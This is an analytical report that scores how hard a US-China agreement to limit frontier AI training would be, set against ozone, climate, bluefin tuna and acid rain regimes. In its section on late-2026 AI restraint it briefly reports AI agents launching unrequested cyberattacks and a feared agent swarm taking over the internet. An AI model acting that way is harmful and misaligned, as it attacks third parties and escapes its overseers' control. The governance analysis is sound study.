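# Scoring frontier AI restraint against ozone, climate, fisheries and acid rain: how hard is the cooperation problem?

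## What makes an international problem malign, and which five problems are compared

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and institutions that states use to manage a shared problem, usually built around a treaty. There are regimes for the ozone layer, whaling, trade in endangered species and Atlantic tuna. Political scientists first asked why states create regimes when no world government can enforce their promises. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues trace how, from the 1990s on, researchers increasingly asked which regimes change what states do, and why.

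How hard it is for states to cooperate depends partly on features of the problem itself, apart from any treaty, such as how well states' interests line up and how easy the activity is to watch. Scholars call these features the problem structure. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and several colleagues described a range from benign problems, which are easy for states to solve together, to malign ones, which are hard. The terms don't refer to the size of the damage, so a grave danger can be benign if fixing it is in every state's own interest, and a fairly minor one can be malign.

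The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks. An agreement between the two countries to hold back frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) would also be a regime. This report compares the difficulty of the problem it would face with that of four environmental problems states have already tried to solve: ozone depletion, climate change, the overfishing of Atlantic bluefin tuna, and acid rain in Europe.

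### A good treaty or an easy problem

States can fully comply with a treaty that has no effect on their emissions. Suppose twenty states agree to cut a pollutant by 30 percent, and ten years later all twenty have done it. If cheap natural gas was pushing coal out of their power stations anyway, emissions could have fallen by 30 percent without the treaty.

Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is whether states did what the text required, from effectiveness, which is whether the regime caused them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Effectiveness is much harder to show because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the regime, and evidence that the regime caused the difference. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the sceptical case in 1996, arguing that states keep shallow promises because they are easy to keep, and break deep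 ones. On that view, a high rate of compliance may only mean that states promised little. Mitchell and colleagues take the argument seriously but don't accept its bleakest reading, because scholars have documented many cases in which states did less environmental harm than they would have done without a regime.

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argues that an easy problem can make a treaty look good, but also shapes the treaty that states write. Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas millions of people could smuggle a protected animal or plant. That difference made the Montreal Protocol easier to enforce. It also influenced which enforcement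 rules states adopted and how far they let companies and campaign groups help with monitoring. So if the Montreal Protocol worked better, it is difficult to say how much was due to its design and how much to the small number of factories.

If the Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because of the structure of the ozone problem, using its text as a model for an AI agreement will not produce the same result.

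### Where malignancy comes from

Underdal's account of malignancy has three parts: incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages.

Payoff incongruity, or incongruity for short, is the gap between what is best for one actor and what is best for all actors together. Suppose ten states fish the same stock, and an extra tonne earns a state $10,000 today but reduces everyone's future catch by $30,000 in total, spread evenly. The state that lands the tonne bears only $3,000 of that loss, so it gains $7,000 while the group as a whole loses $20,000. All ten states face the same incentive, so they all keep fishing. If only two states shared the stock, each would bear $15,000 of the loss, which is more than the tonne earns, so even a selfish state would do better by holding back. This is one reason why problems among a few states tend to be easier than global ones, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues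 illustrate with river basins and polar bears. Choosing a radio frequency for distress calls at sea involves no incongruity, because once most ships listen on one frequency, no captain gains by calling on another.

Asymmetry means that the parties stand in different positions towards the problem. In the fishery, every state both causes the problem and suffers from it, so mutual restraint can benefit them all. But if an upstream country's factories foul a river that a downstream country drinks from, the upstream country has to pay for a clean-up and gains nothing from it. Mitchell and colleagues report that negotiations are harder in cases like the river than in cases like the fishery.

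Cleavages are the lines along which the parties divide, and they are cumulative when the same parties end up on the same side every time. Suppose one country is upstream of its neighbour on a river but downwind of its neighbour's smokestacks. Each has something the other wants, so they can trade cleaner water for cleaner air. If the upstream country is also upwind, it has the advantage on both issues, and its neighbour has nothing environmental to offer in return.

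Miles, Underdal and colleagues also counted uncertainty and the parties' capacity to solve problems. Other scholars list different factors. Mitchell finds at least sixteen aspects of problem structure in work by Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss, and much shorter lists elsewhere, and complains that the methods for measuring most of them are rudimentary. Mitchell also objects that Underdal's approach combines everything into a single rating of malign or benign. That rating indicates how difficult cooperation will be but gives little help in predicting what a treaty will contain, because two problems can be equally malign for unrelated reasons and need different remedies. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to score AI restraint on each dimension separately before combining the scores.

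Negotiators have sometimes reached effective agreements on malign problems. In the early twentieth century, several countries were hunting the fur seals of the North Pacific. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the 1911 treaty worked because Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their harvests completely, instead of asking every country for equal restraint. The two states with the most reason to refuse restraint therefore earned income from it.

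### Four environmental precedents

The ozone case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version only required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years. Revisions in 1990 and 1992 replaced the halving with a full phase-out and set earlier deadlines. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

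There have been three main treaties on climate change. The United Nations Framework Convention of 1992 set a general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but no binding emissions targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for industrial countries, which together were to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every state chooses its own pledge and then submits to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a shift from top-down obligations to bottom-up ones.

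Atlantic bluefin tuna is a valuable fish that crosses the ocean and national borders. It is managed by the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which was set up under a 1966 convention and has about fifty members, including the European Union, Japan, the United States and several North African states. ICCAT sets a total catch for each year and divides it into national quotas. It has limited catches in the western Atlantic since the early 1980s, and in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, where most of the fish are, since the late 1990s. For years the eastern quota was well above what ICCAT's own scientists advised, and fleets caught far more than the quota. ICCAT then cut the quota from 29,500 tonnes for 2007 to 13,500 tonnes for 2010. The stock recovered, and quotas have since risen.

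European acid rain came largely from sulphur dioxide, which power stations and factories release when they burn coal and oil. The wind carried it across borders, and lakes in Scandinavia lost their fish partly because of emissions from Britain and central Europe. More than thirty states from both sides of the Iron Curtain, along with the United States and Canada, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in 1979, but the convention set no emission limits. The first limits on sulphur came in a 1985 protocol, which required its parties to cut their emissions, or the flow across their borders, by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993, and which Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

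### AI restraint in late 2026

The fifth problem, AI restraint, has no treaty yet. It means a mutual commitment to hold frontier AI development below what each party could otherwise do. The case to score is a limit on frontier training between the United States and China.

Calls for something of this sort grew louder over the summer of 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter requesting tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, with international coordination. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and publicly warned of the threat to humanity. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models (Amodei, 2026).

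Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

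Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed. Amodei writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, without halting training. Altman also expected progress to stay rapid, though slower than it could be.

The essay sets out three steps. Companies admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible. For this international step Amodei describes a ladder of possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise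 from the most feasible to the least:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves.
4. Full pacing, or even a pause, in which governments agree to limit the overall rate of AI development substantially.

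Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that a country going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may gain a lot of safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The four environmental precedents differ in that none was mainly a contest between military rivals.

A US-China limit on frontier training belongs in the upper half of the ladder. It is on the fourth rung if it caps all frontier training, and closer to the third if it only slows down models that help build the next ones. The lower rungs require much less of the parties, so a high score for a training limit would not be an argument against a ban on AI-made pathogens.

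The order of the rungs is the judgement of one executive with a large commercial stake in the outcome. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a handful of labs in one country setting the limits for everyone. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the coordination it would need "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

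In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. The essay concentrates on legislation, including a speed limit on AI building AI. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on improving the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

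In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks this emphasis is misplaced. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably cannot slow down enough without a deal. Lifland would pause research first, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. The main question is how long the safety work will take. The United States might manage by using up its lead if a year or two is enough, but if the work takes a decade, an agreement with China is close to a requirement, however malign the problem turns out to be.

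### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The essay asked for coordination with China and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them. Stan (2026) reported the commerce ministry's reply two days later under the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

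Less than two weeks after the essay, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Neither text limits what anyone may build or train. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts in the article saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

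The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese account presents this as Xi's view and mentions no joint commitment on AI. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is missing from the official Chinese account, so it is safer not to rely on it much.

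But Trump also used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

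This puts the two governments near the bottom of Amodei's ladder. The dialogue and the incident channel help them communicate but don't restrict AI. The promise about military decisions restricts one use of AI, much as the first rung would, but doesn't limit development. Trump and Xi plan to meet again before the end of the year, at the G20 summit in the United States.

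## Setting up the scoring: what is coded, on what scale and by whom

A coder reads the evidence on a case and turns it into numbers, following written instructions. In the 1990s, the Oslo-Seattle Project and the International Regimes Database did this for international regimes. Miles, Underdal and their colleagues published the Oslo-Seattle results in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, and a team of American and German political scientists built the database. Neither project covered AI, and nobody appears to have published a coding of AI restraint on the six dimensions used here. The AI scores in the following sections are therefore one author's judgements, so readers need to know what that author decided before scoring.

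### What exactly gets a score

Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues (1996) write in *The International Regimes Database as a Tool* that deciding what counts as one case was harder in the first trial runs than the database team had expected. From then on, each coder had to reach a "precoding agreement" with the team before scoring anything.

*International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996) lists what goes into that agreement. The coder names the problem, the regime's dates and boundaries, its separate parts, and the most important actors, including no more than five or six states. The coder describes the problem as an activity or a cost and leaves theoretical labels for later, so a fishery case starts from overfishing rather than a "tragedy of the commons". If a regime has different rules for different sources of the problem, the coder can treat them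 as separate parts. One of the protocol's examples is European acid rain, where sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds each have their own protocol. The acid rain scores here are for sulphur only.

For AI, the activity is training ever more capable models faster than anyone can establish that they are safe. Under the agreement to be scored, the United States and China would each bar, for several years, companies and state laboratories on their own territory from training any model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Developers could keep using their existing models and train new ones below the limit. The important actors are the two governments and the few companies that train frontier models.

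A ban on a narrow use, such as designing biological weapons, would score lower on most dimensions. Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen, so each has a reason to prevent that at home whatever the other does. But a narrow ban might be no easier to check, since a model that designs vaccines looks much like one that designs pathogens from outside.

Both countries would give up more under a full pause than under a limit, and each would have more to gain by breaking it. A pause might be easier to verify, though, because inspectors would only need to check whether any large training run was under way, not measure its size. Moving from one rung of Amodei's ladder to another can therefore make cooperation harder on some dimensions and easier on others, and by different amounts.

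Parties can also disagree about what the problem is. Around the Baltic Sea, some governments wanted to deal with marine pollution, while others mainly wanted to show that East and West could cooperate. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may likewise worry about losing control of AI systems, and others about which country leads. In the scores, loss of control is the problem that a limit would address, and the contest for leadership is one of the things that make it hard to solve.

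### Which year's knowledge counts

The environmental problems look easier now than they did to their negotiators, who didn't know that industry would find replacements for CFCs or that the eastern bluefin stock would recover.

The codebook of the Oslo/Seattle Project (1996) reduces this bias by tying each set of scores to a phase of a regime with a set first and last year. Coders record the type of problem "as perceived by the parties involved at the time". They must judge how close a regime came to the best possible solution by what people knew when they made the decision.

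The same rule applies to the five problems here:

| Problem | Years | What the parties were dealing with |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985–87 | The step from the Vienna Convention, which set no limits, to the Montreal Protocol |
| Acid rain | 1979–85 | The step from the Geneva convention to the 30 percent cut in sulphur |
| Atlantic bluefin tuna | 2006–10 | Cuts to the eastern quota |
| Climate change | 2015 | The Paris Agreement |
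| AI restraint | December 2026 | Early talks on AI risks, with no negotiation on a training limit |

Evidence from after those years doesn't count. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, a scientific panel reported strong evidence that man-made chemicals were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The report came too late to lower ozone's uncertainty score.

The scores would be different for other years. Mitchell points out that a problem's structure can change over time, and that uncertainty in particular tends to fall as the science improves. Climate change was in some ways a different problem in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, than it was in 2015.

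The comparison is also a little unfair to AI because the precedents are scored at a later stage. All four ended in an agreement of some kind, and by the years in the table governments had long been studying each problem and arguing about who should pay. AI restraint is still in the codebook's "pre-regime" phase. Someone scoring ozone in the mid-1970s would probably have given it higher numbers than it gets for 1985–87, so part of any gap between AI and ozone may be due to AI being at an earlier stage.

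There is also less evidence for AI. Historians can read what ministers told one another in private in 1987, but we know the views of the American and Chinese governments in December 2026 mainly from their public statements. Governments that expect to bargain have reasons to misstate what they want.

### The scale

For the type of problem, an Oslo-Seattle coder chooses one of four numbers:

1. "Predominantly benign", which the codebook links to synergy. One party's effort makes the others' efforts more worthwhile, as when ships settle on one distress frequency.
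2. "Mixed", for problems in which benign and malign elements roughly balance.
3. "Predominantly moderately malign", where the trouble is mainly externalities. An externality is a cost that one party's activity places on others, such as sulphur that drifts across a border.
4. "Predominantly strongly malign", where there is a significant element of competition. One party's restraint gives its rivals an opening.

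Coders answer this twice, once for the problem on its own merits and once for the problem as the parties saw it. Between the two, they code hidden agendas, which can make a problem look more benign or more malign to the parties. China's commerce ministry alleged such an agenda when it called Amodei's plan a Cold War script. The perceived version of the problem seems better to use, since negotiators act on what they believe. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) also describe this version when they explain the scale in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*.

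Uncertainty has three levels in the codebook. It is low when experts have both a good theory of cause and effect and solid data on the case, high when they have neither, and intermediate otherwise. An earlier version of the instructions separated good data with poor theory from good theory with poor data, but the team later combined the two. Asymmetry also has three levels, plus a code for cases that the coder cannot determine.

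Scoring all six dimensions from 1 to 4 therefore departs from the codebook. Four levels have the advantage of leaving no midpoint, so an undecided coder has to lean one way or the other. The scores only rank difficulty, so a 4 is harder than a 2 but not twice as hard.

The scale also has to run in the same direction throughout, which it didn't in the International Regimes Database. On its item about the incentive to disobey the rules, 1 means a very strong incentive and 5 means none, but on its item about how many nations cause the problem, 1 means the fewest. Researchers who later analysed the data had to reverse some of the scales. For compliance, they changed 1 to 4, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, and merged 4 and 5 into 1, according to a note on their data, *The International Regimes Database*. In this report, a higher number always means harder cooperation. A 4 on verifiability means that the parties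 can hardly verify anything, and a 4 on reversibility that they can hardly undo anything.

### Where the six dimensions come from

Payoff incongruity and cost asymmetry are two of the three parts of Underdal's account of malignancy. Both also have close relatives in Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, an article from 2001 that tries to explain why international institutions have such different rules. Its list of problem features consists of:

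- distribution problems, which arise when several deals are possible and the parties prefer different ones
- enforcement problems, meaning the strength of each party's incentive to cheat
- the number of actors and the inequalities among them
- uncertainty about behaviour, about the state of the world, and about preferences

The enforcement problem has a precise measure, which is how much a state must care about the future for cooperation to last. Suppose a state earns R each year while everyone cooperates and T in the year it cheats, after which cooperation collapses and it earns P a year for good. Let d be the weight it gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's. In the simplest version of the game, cheating doesn't pay as long as

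d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If cooperation is worth 6 a year, cheating 10 and collapse 2, then d must be at least 4/8, or 0.5. If cheating is worth 22 instead, d must be at least 16/20, or 0.8. The more a state can gain from a single violation, the more patient it has to be. No one can reliably estimate these values for AI or bluefin tuna, so the incongruity scores are a rougher measure of the same temptation to cheat.

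The uncertainty dimension comes from Underdal and from what Koremenos and colleagues call uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning ignorance of an action's consequences. They note that this uncertainty can sometimes make cooperation easier. A party that can't tell whether it will win or lose from a rule may be more willing to accept a fair one. So, unlike with verifiability, it is debatable whether a higher uncertainty score always means harder cooperation.

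Verifiability corresponds to their uncertainty about behaviour. Their example is a ban on biological or chemical weapons technology, where some states may have no way of knowing whether others are complying. Verifiability also draws on the work of Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss, who began their study of compliance at a 1990 workshop of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research body. In the SSRC's *National Implementation and Compliance with International Environmental Accords*, they observe that some activities are easy to monitor, while others can be detected only through very intrusive measures. Arms control negotiators added the question of timing, because it is too late to discover a secret missile programme once the missiles are ready.

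The criterion of concentration of gains comes from the same two scholars. Their 1990 essay points out that some regulated substances have little economic importance while others affect entire economies, and that the distribution of costs across classes and regions can matter. They later reduced the features of the activity itself to a short list in a talk recorded by de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) in *Engaging Countries*: the number of actors, their geographic concentration, the economic value of the activity, the ability to monitor it, and whether large or small organisations carry it out. A few big winners are more likely to organise against restraint than many small ones, so concentrated gains get a higher score.

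Reversibility has the least grounding in earlier work. It isn't one of Underdal's three parts or on the list by Koremenos and colleagues. Two passages touch on it, but neither amounts to a theory. Koremenos and colleagues remark that if a first strike can paralyse the enemy, enforcing an arms control agreement matters far more than how many weapons each side may keep. A single violation could then decide the outcome permanently. Mitchell mentions that states have banned the hunting of some species and only managed the harvest of others, partly because the species faced different threats.

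The six dimensions leave out several recognised features of problems. The number of actors has no score of its own, though it affects incongruity through each party's share of the damage. This omission makes the AI problem look easier, because a two-party agreement ignores developers in other countries who might catch up while the United States and China hold back. The dimensions also leave out uncertainty about preferences. Koremenos and colleagues remark that late in the Cold War each superpower knew fairly well what forces the other had, but not what it wanted. Washington and Beijing are similarly unsure of each other's aims now, which is one reason to give the AI incongruity score a range. Mitchell groups problem features into incentives, capacities, information and norms, and the six dimensions cover incentives and information much better than capacities and norms.

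The scoring also leaves out cumulative cleavages, the third part of Underdal's account. Oslo-Seattle coders scored these only for regimes with two or more components, because they had to check whether the same parties opposed each other on each one. A single limit on training has only one component. But chips, Taiwan and AI could easily all divide the same two countries, so cumulative cleavages serve as a test after the six scores are assigned.

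### The anchors

These anchors, written descriptions of what each number stands for, apply to all five problems. "Main parties" are the states without which an agreement would be pointless.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff incongruity | Restraint pays for each main party even if the others carry on. | Restraint pays for some main parties on their own. The rest gain only if others join. | All main parties gain from joint restraint, but each gains more if only the others hold back. | As for 3, and the parties are rivals, so one that holds back alone falls behind. |
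| Cost asymmetry | The burdens are roughly equal for the parties' size. | The burdens are unequal, but money, technology or extra time could make up the difference. | The burdens are very unequal, and making up the difference would be very expensive or politically difficult. | At least one main party would suffer a lasting loss of position that no payment could make good. |
| Concentration of gains | Many firms and states share the gains of going without restraint fairly evenly. | The gains are widespread, but a few firms or states take an outsized share. | A few firms or states take most of the gains. | As for 3, and at least one main government considers those gains vital to national power. |
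| Verifiability | The parties can see a serious violation from outside within months. | They can find one within about a year by checking reported data against independent records. | They can find one only with inspectors on site, or only after more than a year. | They would probably miss one even with inspectors on site. |
| Uncertainty | The parties agree on the size of the danger, where it begins and what would reduce it. | They agree on two of these points. | They agree on one. | They agree on none. |
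| Reversibility | The parties could undo the worst likely outcome within about ten years. | They could undo it within about fifty years. | It would take longer, or they could undo only part of it. | They could not undo it. |

The incongruity anchors closely follow the codebook's four types of problem. A concern with relative gains, meaning gains judged against a rival's, raises the score from 3 to 4. For reversibility, the "outcome" can be environmental or human harm, the spread of a capability, or the advantage that a party gains by breaking its commitment, and the worst of these decides the score. The cut-offs of ten and fifty years are arbitrary, but they are meant to stop coders from stretching a word like "slowly" to fit the case.

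The scoring can be tested on the fur seal treaty of 1911, which is outside the comparison. Every sealing country did better if all of them held back, but each could earn more by hunting while the others stopped. Their rivalry over skins was commercial rather than a struggle for power. Incongruity is therefore a 3. The treaty banned hunting at sea, which cost Canada and Japan more than it cost Russia and the United States, whose islands held most of the breeding seals. Payments made up the difference, so cost asymmetry is a 2. A coder might give incongruity a 4 because fur companies competed too, so the anchor needs a note that "rivals" means states that fear each other's strength.

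### One coder or two

The database team also held trials. The preface to Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, mentions two of them and plans for a manual on how to answer the main questions. Even with a manual, experts can read the same evidence differently when a question calls for judgement, such as how far the important actors agreed on the nature of a problem, rather than a fact on record, such as the date of a treaty. Breitmeier and colleagues recommended some caution with answers that rest on judgement and planned to have two people code every case, so that the team could assess how well the two coders agreed.

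Breitmeier and colleagues reported in 2011 that the finished database divides 23 regimes into 92 elements. Two experts independently coded 80 of these and a single expert coded the other 12, which produced 172 codings. In most pairs, one expert had a background in political science and the other in law. The Oslo-Seattle team instead wrote case studies of 14 regimes and derived the codes from them. The ozone and acid rain regimes are in both data sets, and climate change and ICCAT are in the database, so experts have coded all four precedents before, though not with these anchors.

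The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is how often they choose the same number. Suppose two people each score the five problems on the six dimensions, which makes 30 scores, and they match on 18. That is 60 percent agreement. But two people who picked numbers from 1 to 4 at random would also match a quarter of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

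Kappa here is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. This measure is a bit too strict for a ranked scale, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 4. A weighted version counts a one-point gap as a third of a full disagreement and a two-point gap as two thirds. If nine of the twelve mismatches are one point apart and the other three are two points apart, weighted kappa is 0.60. Most of the disagreement in this example is between neighbouring scores, which would have little effect on a comparison of the five problems.

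A single author can't calculate any of this. The next best thing is to give each AI score a range that covers every number a careful reader could defend using the same anchors and evidence. "3, range 3 to 4" means that 3 is the best judgement and that a 4 would be reasonable. The database's forms similarly let coders record their uncertainty and add a comment.

A range of this kind covers doubts the author is aware of and isn't a statistical margin of error. If the author has misunderstood how Chinese AI companies work, for example, the right score may lie outside it. A second person could easily test the scores by filling in the same 30 cells before reading the author's answers.

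### Where a coder can go wrong

A coder can easily score the treaty by mistake instead of the problem it was meant to solve. The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, which makes staying out less attractive. A coder who counts that rule will give ozone a lower incongruity score than it deserves, because the rule was part of the solution. Koremenos and colleagues make a similar distinction between the number of actors, which belongs to the problem, and membership, which the negotiators choose. They add that old choices eventually become part of the situation later negotiators face. By 2006 ICCAT had been setting eastern bluefin quotas for years, so its existence and early rules count as given for 2006–10, but the cuts that followed do not.

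Another danger is counting one fact under two dimensions. If a limit on training preserved the American lead over China, the lasting disadvantage to China would belong under cost asymmetry. The temptation for either country to race ahead while the other keeps its word belongs under incongruity. Similarly, how long a violation stays hidden belongs under verifiability, and whether the other side could still recover after finding it belongs under reversibility. The verifiability anchors therefore use months and years and don't mention whether detection comes "in time". A year's delay in detection would be tolerable for ozone and might be disastrous for AI, but that difference should affect only the reversibility score.

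Some facts have two separate effects. The small number of CFC factories made production easy to monitor, which lowers ozone's verifiability score. It also meant that a few companies took most of the profit, which raises ozone's score for concentration of gains. Coders can count both effects as long as they say so.

The hardest error to rule out is choosing the anchors after seeing the answer. Someone who expects AI to be the most malign problem can write descriptions of a 4 that only AI could meet. The incongruity anchors are fairly safe from this error because their wording follows a 1996 codebook. The top anchors for cost asymmetry and concentration of gains are less safe because someone thinking about the United States and China would naturally use the phrases "loss of position" and "national power". Environmental problems can score a 4 on both dimensions, for instance if a limit on oil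 would permanently weaken a state that depends on exporting it. Even so, a 4 for AI on either one deserves more suspicion than a 4 on incongruity.

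## Scoring payoff incongruity: does restraint pay for each party alone?

Suppose that N equal countries share a resource such as the atmosphere. One of them can do something that earns it a private gain b and causes a total harm d, which all N countries, itself included, bear equally. A selfish country holds back on its own only if

b < d/N

because d/N is the part of the harm that it feels. The countries together are better off without the activity whenever

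b < d

Payoff incongruity is the gap between these two conditions. Suppose one country's activity causes $100 million of harm, split equally among five countries including itself, so each bears $20 million. If the activity earns $12 million, the country drops it whatever the others do. If it earns $40 million, the country goes ahead although the group loses $60 million, and a treaty could make everyone better off. If it earns $150 million, the gain exceeds all the harm, and the five have no joint reason to stop it. If the same harm were split among fifty countries, each would bear only $2 million, so even the $12 million activity would go ahead.

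Real countries aren't equal. For the precedents, 1/N has to give way to the share of the harm that a particular country actually bears.

### The four precedents

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits to Americans of limiting CFCs, in figures the economist Scott Barrett discusses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The agency put the American cost of carrying out the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It estimated that Americans would gain $3,575 billion if all parties carried it out, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided through 2165. If the United States acted alone, Americans would still gain $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost.

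Those benefits depend heavily on the value placed on a life and the weight given to people not yet born. But even if the agency overstated them fiftyfold, acting alone would still bring $27 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. A bigger problem is that the agency published its analysis after the 1987 signing, and the scores use only what people knew by the time of the signing. However, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had already concluded during the negotiations that the benefits far outweighed the costs. And the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 without waiting for a treaty.

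Ozone gets a 2 rather than a 1 because not every main party saw the problem this way. The European Community, the other big producer, wasn't convinced that the danger justified deep cuts and resisted them until late in the talks. A coder who trusts the American calculations could still defend a 1.

For climate change, the gap is much wider. In 2010 a US government working group estimated that 7 to 23 percent of the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide would fall on the United States. By 2015 the government valued the worldwide damage at about $36 a tonne, so each tonne the United States emitted did roughly $2.50 to $8.30 of damage at home. If the United States considered only that domestic damage, it would make only the cuts that cost less than that per tonne, while the world would benefit from every cut that costs less than $36. China was in a similar position, with about a sixth of the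 damage, or some $6 a tonne at the same valuation, according to William Nordhaus's 2010 RICE model.

China also had its own reason to burn less coal, because the smoke was making people in its cities ill. That made some restraint worthwhile for China regardless of the treaty, but not nearly as much as the Paris goals required. Climate change gets a 3.

Bluefin tuna is harder to protect because a fish left in the water can be caught by the next boat. In the ten-state fishery from the start of this comparison, a tonne earned $10,000 at once and cost the state that landed it $3,000 in future catches. If rivals catch half of what that state spares, holding back saves it only $1,500, and if they catch all of it, holding back saves nothing. So each captain has a reason to hurry, even one who knows the stock is collapsing. For 2007, scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes, roughly half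 the quota, and they later estimated that fleets had taken about 61,000.

The European Union held about 57 percent of the eastern bluefin quota. A single owner with that share would lose $17,100 of future catch for each tonne it caught, worth $10,000, so it should have held back even if nobody else did. But French, Italian and Spanish boats competed with one another as well as with Libyan and Turkish ones, so the share that mattered to the people fishing was far smaller. Bluefin gets a 3 because the rivalry was fierce but commercial, and a 4 requires states that fear each other's strength.

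With acid rain, how much of a country's pollution falls at home depends on the wind. A 1977 OECD study found that five of the eleven countries it covered, including Norway and Sweden, received more than half of their sulphur from abroad. Roughly a third of the sulphur Britain emitted fell at home, and most of the rest fell in the sea or on its neighbours. A third is much more than any country's share of climate damage, so countries had more reason to clean up on their own. The share of the sulphur isn't quite the share of the harm, though, because a tonne did more damage to Scandinavia's thin soils and poorly protected lakes than to most of England.

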